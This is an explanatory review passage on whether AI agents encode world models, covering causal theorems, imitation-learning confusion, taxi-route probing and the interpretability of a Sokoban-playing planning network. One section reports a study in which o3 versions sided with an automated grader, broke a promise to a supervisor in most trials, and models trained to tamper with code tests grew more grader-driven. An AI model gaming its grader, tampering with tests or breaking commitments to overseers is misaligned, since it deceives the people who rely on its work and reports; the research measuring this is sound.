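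They used a simpler set of goals, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the door, for example, ten openings in a row have a probability of about 0.028. The agent would prefer a goal of two failures in a row (0.09) to the ten openings, but not a goal of three (0.027). From the point where its preference switches, the investigator can estimate the door's chance of opening at about 0.72.

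The recovered models became more accurate as the agents gained experience. At a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Yet all the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, and the average error shrank with goal depth at roughly the rate in the theorem. Nayebi later proved a version of the theorem that helps to explain this. It requires only a low average failure rate over the test goals, and it also covers agents that choose partly at random.

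The agents in this experiment, however, were model-based. The procedure had access only to their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether it can recover an existing model, but gives no evidence that an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

### When the environment changes

An agent that can pursue new goals in a familiar building may still fail when someone alters the building. *Discovering Agents* defines agency by the ability to adapt to such changes. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about what this ability requires. It models the environment as a causal diagram with a probability distribution for each variable given its causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing its value.

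Suppose a program uses body temperature to diagnose infections, which cause fever. If every patient takes a drug that brings their temperature down to normal, the reading carries no information about infection, and the program should rely on how common infections are. If infections become more common, a patient with a fever is more likely to be infected than before. A program that adjusts correctly to both changes has to treat infection as the cause and fever as the effect, even though its training data could have shown the same correlation if fever caused infection.

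Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of the type they consider, if an agent makes the best decision under a large enough set of interventions, an investigator can work out the causal diagram and its probabilities from the agent's policies. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the recovered diagram may miss weak causal links. To recover the diagram and probabilities, the investigator applies one intervention with some probability and another the rest of the time, and finds the mixture at which the agent's decision changes.

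Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and show that adapting to interventions requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a state consists of a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer. An agent that has learned that the heater raises both can plan for any goal involving either one without knowing which drives the other, and the transition probabilities are usually compatible with both possibilities. But if someone puts the thermometer in iced water, an agent that has the relationship backwards will expect the room to get colder.

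Even perfect transition probabilities leave out another kind of causal knowledge. Nayebi proves that they do not in general determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose that pushing and pulling each open a door half the time. The latch might be stuck on a random half of attempts, so that neither action works. Or the door might open only to a push on a random half of attempts and only to a pull on the rest. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, but after a failed push, a pull would have worked only in the second case.

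The 2024 theorem has a more serious limitation for this question: it covers only decisions that do not influence the environment, such as a diagnosis, which doesn't change whether the patient has an infection. It shows that the agent must encode how the world works, but not that it must encode what its own actions bring about. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do have effects. The theorem about long-term goals is more direct evidence that an agent must encode the effects of its own actions.

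### Imperfect agents, hidden states and single goals

That theorem requires one failure rate to cover every goal up to a given depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that no imperfect agent can stay within a fixed failure rate as depth increases without limit, at least if its choices are deterministic and depend only on the current state and the goal. Small shortfalls could add up. An agent whose chance of success is 1 per cent below the best possible at each sub-goal has about 37 per cent of the best overall chance after 100 sub-goals, and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Theorem 1 still applies at depths where an imperfect agent of this kind stays within the failure rate, but the agent can't do so at the depths needed to guarantee an almost exact model.

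Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time, using goals that depend on no other transition. For the door, a failure rate of 0.1 on such goals gives a maximum error of about 0.03 at depth 101, half the figure from Theorem 1. The agent may encode that door accurately while encoding almost nothing about the rest of the building. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can certify an agent's model only where the investigator already knows that probability. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) contains a similar theorem, in which competence with a limited set of actions implies a model of what those actions do.

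Theorem 1 also requires the agent to observe the whole state, which a robot with a camera almost never can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents with incomplete observations. The extended theorem applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent has unlimited time, so by moving at random it will eventually push the door as often as the goal requires. Only its first move requires judgement, because that move commits it to one of the two goals. It could then achieve that goal without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concerned only its own observations would not need to encode the underlying world.

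Nayebi deals with hidden states by having the agent bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. For example, a robot in a corridor may have seen someone lock the door at the far end on some days but not on others. The corridor looks the same every day, but the right bet on reaching the next room is a confident no if the robot saw the door being locked and a confident yes otherwise. If its memory were identical in both cases, it would bet the same way and often lose, so a low failure rate requires different memories. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* makes the related point that an agent that has to work out its task from experience, instead of receiving a description of it, must hold any information about its world in memory. These results tell us more about a system's internals than theorems about its choices do. However, they apply only to distinctions that the bets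 test, and a yes-or-no bet can show which outcome is more likely without showing by how much.

Many trained systems pursue a single reward and cannot pursue whatever goal they are given. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) derives how much the best policy for one reward reveals about its environment. To represent complete ignorance at the start, it treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. With $N$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^N$ policies that assign one action to each state, and each is the best policy in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore provides $N \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment.

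In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, knowing the best policy for a task gives an observer about 46 bits of information about the environment. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so even one yes-or-no fact about each would take up to 1,900 bits. Being perfect at one task therefore requires very little information about the environment as a whole. The 46-bit figure is the same for every policy, including one that always takes the same action. The observer gains this information by learning that the policy is the best one, a fact the system itself may not represent anywhere.

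### What a lookup table would show

Richens and colleagues state that they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. A lookup table shows why this caution is necessary. A machine could consist only of a long list of situations and goals, with an action beside each. If the actions are good enough, the machine satisfies the assumptions of Theorem 1, and an investigator can recover the door's probability from it in the usual way. Yet the machine only looks up actions and carries them out, without ever predicting anything.

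Such a table could be built, because the recovery procedure needs only a small selection of goals. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Fifty goals for each would take 100,000 rows, and another 400 rows could list the way from any state to any other. A phone could easily store that table, but it would be useless for other goals. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes, and no network has room for a separate answer to each. An agent that can handle any goal would need a more compact way to generate its answers, and stored information about what actions do is a good candidate. Success at goals unlike those in training is therefore better evidence of a model than success at familiar ones.

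The table encodes the effects of actions without using any representation of them. A system that does use one responds differently to internal changes. Suppose a robot behaves exactly as the table does, but stores the number 0.7 for the door and calculates all its choices from it. If an investigator changes the number to 0.2, the switching point for ten pushes moves from 7 to 2, and the robot may also start taking another route to the next room. Changing one row of the table changes only one choice.

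*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves a similar equivalence for systems that learn by imitation. Some of these systems predict what will happen next, such as the next few seconds of video, then infer the action that goes with that future. Others go straight from observation to action. Every system of the first kind has a counterpart of the second kind that behaves identically. A driving system might predict that the car will slow down at a junction, because drivers usually brake there, without comparing braking with not braking. For Yu, the important question is whether a system compares the futures that different actions would lead to. A system can therefore predict the future and use its predictions, yet still lack information about what its own actions would change.

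The recovery procedure may also give the wrong impression of what a system represents. It yields the true probability only because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds. If an agent acted consistently on a false estimate of 0.4, the same questions would recover a figure close to 0.4. An agent could also contain an accurate model but plan too badly for its choices to reveal it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might then find information that their procedure would miss.

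They are more sceptical about using causal interventions to establish that a network has a world model. They argue that an agent that responds correctly to changes in its internal model must already have a causal model, so the reasoning risks being circular. That would be a serious problem if experimenters assumed that behaviour would change in the right way. But experimenters can measure whether it does, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with their box-pushing network, and the predicted change may not appear.

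## Tests that change what an action leads to

The theorems apply to systems that succeed at a very wide range of goals, and few trained networks do. Experimenters can test other systems by changing what an action leads to, what the result is worth or what the system believes about either, and checking whether its behaviour adjusts.

### Two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left one gives cheese, worth 1.0 to the learner, and the right one gives grapes, worth 0.8. One kind of learner stores a single value for each action. After enough practice, it stores 1.0 for left and 0.8 for right, so it presses left. Then the cheese goes mouldy and becomes worthless. The stored values haven't changed, so the learner presses left again. With a learning rate of 0.1, each mouldy piece lowers the left lever's stored value by a tenth, to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73. The learner switches to grapes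 only after three wasted presses. If the experimenter turned off learning after practice, the learner would keep pressing left.

Another learner stores which lever yields which food and, separately, what each food is worth. Once it learns that the cheese is worthless, perhaps by tasting a piece away from the machine, it calculates a value of 0 for the left lever and 0.8 for the right. It switches to the right lever at once, like the rats that stopped working for food they no longer wanted.

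A network can switch immediately without having any information about which lever yields cheese. If the cheese often went mouldy during practice, and a red lamp came on whenever it did, the network could simply learn to press right when the lamp was lit. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) trained a network with two pathways to navigate to whichever of two goals a cue indicated. One goal came up more often. The complete network could reach the rarer goal when the cue called for it, but when the researchers disabled one pathway, the rest of the network always headed for the more frequent goal, whatever the cue. Only trials with the rarer goal could expose this habit. But practice had covered both goals, so even the complete network might have learned a separate set of moves for each cue.

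### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's recorded actions very well but fails badly on the road, because the light comes on only after the network has braked. A network given pictures without the dashboard has to rely on what is on the road, such as a pedestrian in front of the car, and drives better.

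De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by showing the network the previous action. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves on new recordings better than a network that didn't, but scored lower when it played. They also cite another team's driving results, in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that didn't, but drove little more than half as far (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4.

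To remedy the problem, they trained one network to work with any selection of its inputs, then let it act in the environment with different selections and favoured those that earned more reward. In the two control tasks, this method took tens of trial runs to identify the inputs that caused the expert's actions. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes the problem as common, and tries to reduce it with data on where people look.

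The confused driver is wrong about why the expert brakes, which is a separate question from what braking does. But its excellent score on the recordings shows that a system can copy an expert well while knowing little about either. Recordings can also lack the necessary information. If every recording shows someone pressing the left lever, more recordings of the same kind won't show whether the right lever is better or worse. Yu proves that, in a family of environments with two actions, any learner that has only demonstrations must do worse than the best policy in some of them, while a single informative trial can be enough to avoid any loss.

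### Recordings that contain experiments

Demonstrations are more useful if they show the expert finding things out. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to imitate an expert in a world of five variables, A to E. The causal links between the variables were new in each episode. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see which others changed. It was then told which variable to maximise, and made the best possible change.

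In all the training episodes, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the network, now choosing its own actions, in episodes where D was the strongest influence on E. It still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best policy much more closely than they matched any of several simpler rules, such as repeating whichever change had moved the target most, or relying on correlations. Correlations are a poor guide to action. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives the example of students who spend the least time on problem sets and tend to get the highest grades, which is no reason for a struggling student to do less work.

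The system's weights were fixed during the test, so it must have adjusted by using what it had just observed. This is good evidence that it had learned a general way to find and use causal links, not just a list of familiar ones. However, it had practised working out a new set of links in every episode, and only the link from D to E was new. The worlds were also tiny, and the expert's demonstrations were close to perfect.

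Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In their game, the winning object was the odd one out in colour, shape or texture, and the player had to find out by experiment which property counted. The prompt contained four worked examples that together used only two of the properties. Chinchilla could play correctly when the third property counted, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

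### Detours in Manhattan

A route planner that has a map can recover from a wrong turn. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between Manhattan intersections without showing them a map. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes under varied traffic, and some from random routes. Nearly all their turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

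Legal turns are weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues point out that in a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 spaces high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. They therefore interfered with the rides by replacing the network's turn, with a fixed probability at each step, with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a route to the destination. The table gives the percentage of valid rides.

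| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The streets led to the same places as before, so these detours tested whether the networks could use their information about the city at positions off their original routes. The network trained on random wandering had a large advantage because its 91 million training routes included many turns away from the destination. The shortest-route network was trained on 2.9 million routes, none with a detour. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the wandering network's own routes, even that map contained streets with impossible directions and nonexistent flyovers. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

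Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the wandering network. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections they tested, they could tell from the network's activations, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They also showed that the network used this information. They took pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves. With the taxi at one intersection, they replaced the network's representation of its position with the representation of the other. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then made the move that would have been right at the other intersection. Inserting the representation of a random intersection produced that move in 8 per cent of cases.

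The network's problem was keeping track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activations. When the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the signal for its true position weakens. The pattern for a different intersection can then become stronger, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. Detours put the taxi in this situation. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout the ride, success in their version of the detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. This removed only about a quarter of the failures, so a weak position signal may not be the whole explanation. Even so, the network's internal map was clearly not the incoherent one that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed.

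By contrast, the same method could reliably identify only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections in the activations of the networks trained on shortest routes, and these networks almost never passed the detour test. They seem to fail mainly because information is missing, although a probe in the original study had read their position correctly in more than 90 per cent of cases. Nobody could have told from the rides alone that one network had a good map but was losing its place on it, while the others had a poor map.

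### Orbits without a law of force

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation also predicts how that path would change if, for example, the sun suddenly lost half its mass.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict planetary positions, which it did accurately even for solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. The forces it output were inaccurate, although a network whose predictions relied on Newton's law should learn this task easily. When a program searched for the formula that best described these forces, the formula it found was nonsensical. The formula also changed with the sample of solar systems, which suggests that the network had learned a patchwork of rules.

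The failure may have come from the way the network received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any other two, so the network had to learn the layout of space. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. A network given a long stretch of the orbit then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When given only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

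Training on prediction can produce either kind of model, depending on fairly simple design choices. Accurate predictions of undisturbed orbits are not enough to tell which kind a network has learned. Neither network acts on anything, so even the Newtonian one has no information about the effects of its own actions.

### Foreseeing side effects

An agent may know the immediate result of an action but miss what follows from it. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested this in artificial systems of 10 or 20 linked variables. The agent chose among six actions, each of which set the value of a variable. An action counted as unsafe if it pushed a variable further down the causal chain past a limit within three steps. Before choosing, the agent used a learned model to simulate each action, and it could decline to act if none looked safe.

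The score was 0 for a planner that simulated the true system and 1 for a planner that assumed its actions would change nothing. In the systems with 10 variables, a model that learned a separate mechanism for each variable scored 0.25, against 0.31 for the best conventional model, a difference that could be due to chance. When the actions set two variables at once, which had never happened in training, the scores were 0.18 and 0.28, a clearer gap. With 20 variables, the scores for single changes were 0.41 and 0.53. Even the best agent still took harmful actions that better predictions would have avoided. These agents were all model-based, so the results are not evidence about model-free systems.

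An earlier version of the same work had reported that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Madapathi has withdrawn that claim. The causal model had learned no causal links. The old task only tested whether a model could predict that setting a variable to a certain value would give it that value, which required no information about side effects. The transformer failed because the values lay outside its training range.

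### Changing what a model believes about reward

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a language model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by giving copies of the same model different beliefs.

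They trained each copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain style of code, such as a compact way of building lists, while users preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers measured

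$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, U_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, U_f)$$

where $R$ is the share of programs with style $f$. In the first term the grader ($G$) prefers $f$ and users ($U$) prefer the alternative, and in the second term it is the other way round. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with users.

The opposing preferences are essential. In early trials with only one preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required the compact style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers also did not state the preferences in a prompt, because models sometimes recognised such a prompt as a test and chose what they inferred the testers wanted.

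To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users scored as slightly favoring the grader.

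They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The model became more likely to side with the grader during the run, while its preferences between other authorities changed much less. In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. When its documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time and an early version 40 per cent. When the roles were reversed, the late version broke it 9 per cent of the time and the early version 24 per cent.

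Models that had learned in training to cheat by tampering with the tests of their code responded more strongly to beliefs about the grader than the original models did. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one style feature was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

The task and the available actions were the same for both copies of the late o3 version, so the large difference in promise-breaking is strong evidence that the model's choices depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. It is less clear that the model was acting to get a reward it expected, because a model that treated the grader's wishes as instructions would show the same gap. The evidence that the gap grew during training comes from a single run, and training on the documents may have changed the models in ways that nobody checked.

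A small gap is harder to interpret because the model may not aim to satisfy the grader, or it may have learned the grader's preference but failed to recall it while working. Højmark and colleagues found that models could state the new information correctly when asked directly but didn't always use it in more complex tasks.

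## Plans inside a network trained to push boxes

Behavioural tests can show that a system adjusts when its actions have new effects, but they reveal little about what changed inside it. Researchers have made the most progress in explaining the mechanism behind such behaviour with a small network of about 1.3 million weights that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. They have found where it stores its future moves, overwritten them, and traced many of the weights that produce them.

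### The game and the network

In the version that researchers use, the board is 8 by 8 squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and stepping into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and a box against an outer wall can only slide along that wall. One careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Even pushing a box onto a target can be a mistake if it then blocks the only way to another box.

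In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 such levels by model-free reinforcement learning. A network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and received a small penalty for every step. Its layers preserve the layout of the board, with a separate set of activations for each square. The version that later researchers studied most has three such layers and runs through them three times before each move. It carries its activations over to the next move, so it can continue a calculation that it began earlier.

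After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99 per cent of levels outside its training set, while a rival system with a built-in predictive model solved 84 per cent. Although the network had trained only on levels with four boxes, its success rate fell by 3.5 per cent on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by a system's behavior rather than its internal workings. They asked whether the network could cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra time, as a planner should.

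### Extra time before the first move

Extra time before the first move should help a network that is still working out a route, but not one that gives a fixed response to a picture. Guez and colleagues made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, and its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent. A simpler network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve.

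Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found that six extra steps improved its performance by 4.7 per cent. In the levels that it solved only with this extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. They also noticed that the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward.

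The circles seem to give the network more time to compute. Most of them started within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push does the most damage, and forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about 75 per cent of these early circles. The researchers also trained versions of the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. In these versions, standing still replaced many of the circles, and the total number of idle steps stayed roughly the same.

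Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built levels in which the extra time the network needs should depend on the length of a corridor. One box stands beside a target at the mouth of the corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target is a tempting first move, but it seals the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the network solved at least half of the levels with no extra time. To solve at least half, it needed two extra steps at 10 squares and three at 14. This pattern makes sense if information about the far end has to travel back along the corridor before it can affect the first push.

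The network's use of extra time suggests planning but doesn't prove it, because a network could also use that time to improve a rough guess in some other way. The 2024 study found no correlation between the number of extra steps the network needed for a level and the amount of work the level required from A*, a standard search algorithm. If the network does search for routes, it probably searches differently from A*.

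### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. A system must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and asked two questions about each square. From which direction, if any, will the player later step onto it? In which direction, if any, will the player later push a box off it? Each question has five possible answers: the four directions and "never". The correct answers depend on what the network does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each game ended.

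They then trained linear probes to predict the answers. The smallest probes received only one layer's 32 activations for one square, and had 160 adjustable numbers, too few to compute a route themselves. These probes did far better than similar ones that received the raw board. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. A similar probe in the 2024 study correctly predicted over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance.

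The network's plan is more like a set of directions tied to places on the board than a list of moves such as "left, left, up, right". Bush and colleagues tested for such a list by using probes to read the actions one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many adjustable numbers but did only slightly better than probes that received the raw board.

The arrows change during the first few steps of a level. They spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often along several routes at once, until the pieces join. In some levels, the first arrows lead a box into a corridor where the player could not get behind it to push. A few rounds of calculation later, they follow a longer route that works. In others, the arrows for two boxes first lead to the same target, and then those for one box change to lead elsewhere. Bush and colleagues take such revisions as evidence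 that the network evaluates its plans.

They also altered levels during play. When they put a new wall across a planned route, the arrows moved to another route in all five of their published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in three examples and stayed the same in two. The researchers suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops improving them. A few hand-made levels cannot give a reliable success rate. But the weights were fixed, so when the plan changed, the network must have used what it had already learned about pushes and walls.

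### Steering the network onto a longer route

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. Each set consisted of rotations and reflections of 25 designs. Without intervention, the network took the short route.

The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate arrow to the activations of the first square on the long route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random directions of similar size. The table gives the percentage of successes.

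| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random | Box's route | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random directions sometimes worked too, and results varied widely between them, so a change of route alone would have been weak evidence. The probe directions were much more successful, especially in the third layer. In the published examples, the network's arrows then followed the long route. The researchers had supplied only the first arrow, and the network computed the rest.

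Taufeeque and colleagues objected in 2024 that these were toy levels, most of which required little long-term planning. They made more precise changes on hard levels from the standard collection. Changing the arrow for a box altered its movement as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases, but changing the arrow for the player worked in only 7.1 per cent. Many failures with boxes came from directions that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers counted a case as a success if any alternative direction worked, the figures rose to 82.5 and 20.7 per cent. The network usually returned to a better plan once they stopped changing its activations. On difficult levels, the planned routes of the boxes influence the network's moves much more than the planned steps of the player do.

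### How the network builds a route

The steering experiments did not show how the network forms the arrows. In their 2025 paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of the process to individual weights. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and found they could read the plan without a probe. In a channel for "box right", for example, a strong value on a square means a box there will go right.

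They call such channels path channels. Twenty of the 59 path channels track boxes, ten track the player and 29 combine several directions. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the other 37 channels, and the rest hold information such as the positions of the targets or the player's next move.

Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, which cover about 10 to 50 steps ahead. It stores the later crossing in a long-term channel while the earlier crossing blocks it from the short-term channels. Once the first box has passed, the network moves the later crossing into a short-term channel.

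Weights that respond to the picture of the board start a route by putting the first values near boxes and targets. Plan-extension kernels then lengthen the route. A kernel is a small grid of weights, here 3 by 3, that the network applies at every square to calculate a new value from that square and its neighbours.

In a simplified example of how the kernels work, a box is in column 2 of an empty corridor and its target is in column 6. The player has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The picture has already produced strong "box right" values in columns 2 and 5. A forward kernel now strengthens column 3, because a box pushed right from column 2 ends up there. A backward kernel strengthens column 4, because a box pushed right from there ends up in column 5. All four columns now have strong "box right" values, which completes the route.

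The kernels therefore encode that a push moves a box one square in the direction of the push, a rule the network learned in training. Other kernels carry values from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it.

Targets and walls contribute negative values, which stop a route from spreading into squares where it should not go. The kernels can also carry negative values back along a route and erase it. In one level of 20 by 20 squares, a route growing backwards from a target reached a fork, continued straight ahead, turned and ran into a wall. Negative values spread from the wall towards the fork until the other branch, which led to the box, became stronger. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the planned route went straight through the wall.

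They repeated this test in 512 levels, at points where part of a plan had suddenly weakened beside a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 49 per cent in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also settle competition between routes. When a box can leave a square in two directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other, and the slightly stronger one soon dominates. In a level with two equally good routes, deleting the connections between the two channels left both routes active.

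To act on the winning route, the network first copies it into the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player must stand behind the box to push it. Other kernels in those channels connect the player to the box. Another set of channels then picks out the direction stored at the player's current square, and the final layers turn this direction into the next move.

### Tests of the mechanism

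If the path channels hold the long-term plan, erasing their memory should do more harm than erasing the other channels' memory. Taufeeque and colleagues set the stored values of chosen channels to zero and let the network recalculate them from the current picture. The channels regained whatever the network could work out from that picture but lost what it had built up over earlier steps. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, against 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. There are more path channels, but erasing the memory of a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

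The researchers also changed the values in the channels to make the network take a different action. This worked in 86.3 per cent of cases with the box channels, 53.2 per cent with the player channels and 88.1 per cent with both. It worked in about 99 per cent of cases with channels that hold only the next move, but those are so close to the output that the result reveals little about planning. All these figures use the more generous count, in which success with any one alternative action is enough. By that count, the earlier probes had scored 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the player, so the improvement is small for boxes and large for the player. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that the probes relied partly on channels that only correlate with the plan.

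Understanding the mechanism also helped the researchers repair a failure. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. On a 40-by-40 board, its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. To lengthen them, they multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2, and the network solved the level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. The adjustment lengthened routes across the whole board, unlike a change to one row of a lookup table.

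Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar mechanisms. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each. All four had forward and backward kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition between directions. In the original network, that pattern appeared within the first 1 per cent of training.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it formed plans. The agents had no access to the web or to the paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote, but they recovered an average of 8.33 of that paper's 11 main findings. They did best on findings from probes and less well on those from interventions, and they missed the finding that routes grow from both ends. The language models behind the agents may have encountered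 the paper in training, but other agent systems built on the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings, so recall is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### A grid-shaped network and a grid-shaped game

The network's design makes this kind of plan unusually easy to learn. It has a set of activations for each square, and its kernels pass values to neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box to a neighbouring square. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with an ordinary one, the network solved only 74 per cent of levels. The designers chose the layout but not what the activations would represent, and the same layout could have served a network that reacted only to nearby walls and boxes.

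Bush and colleagues respond to this concern with results from three other networks. One runs a single layer nine times per move, and another runs nine layers once. The third is a ResNet, a common type of image-processing network, which has no memory between moves. In all three, the researchers could read the same two kinds of arrow with probes and could steer the network, although in two cases they had to make the added directions four times as strong. In the ResNet, the plan took shape from one layer to the next instead of over repeated rounds. These results show that a network can develop a plan without this form of memory. They don't fully answer the objection, because all three networks also preserve the layout of the board. The 2025 paper on path channels acknowledges that other types of network may learn a different method.

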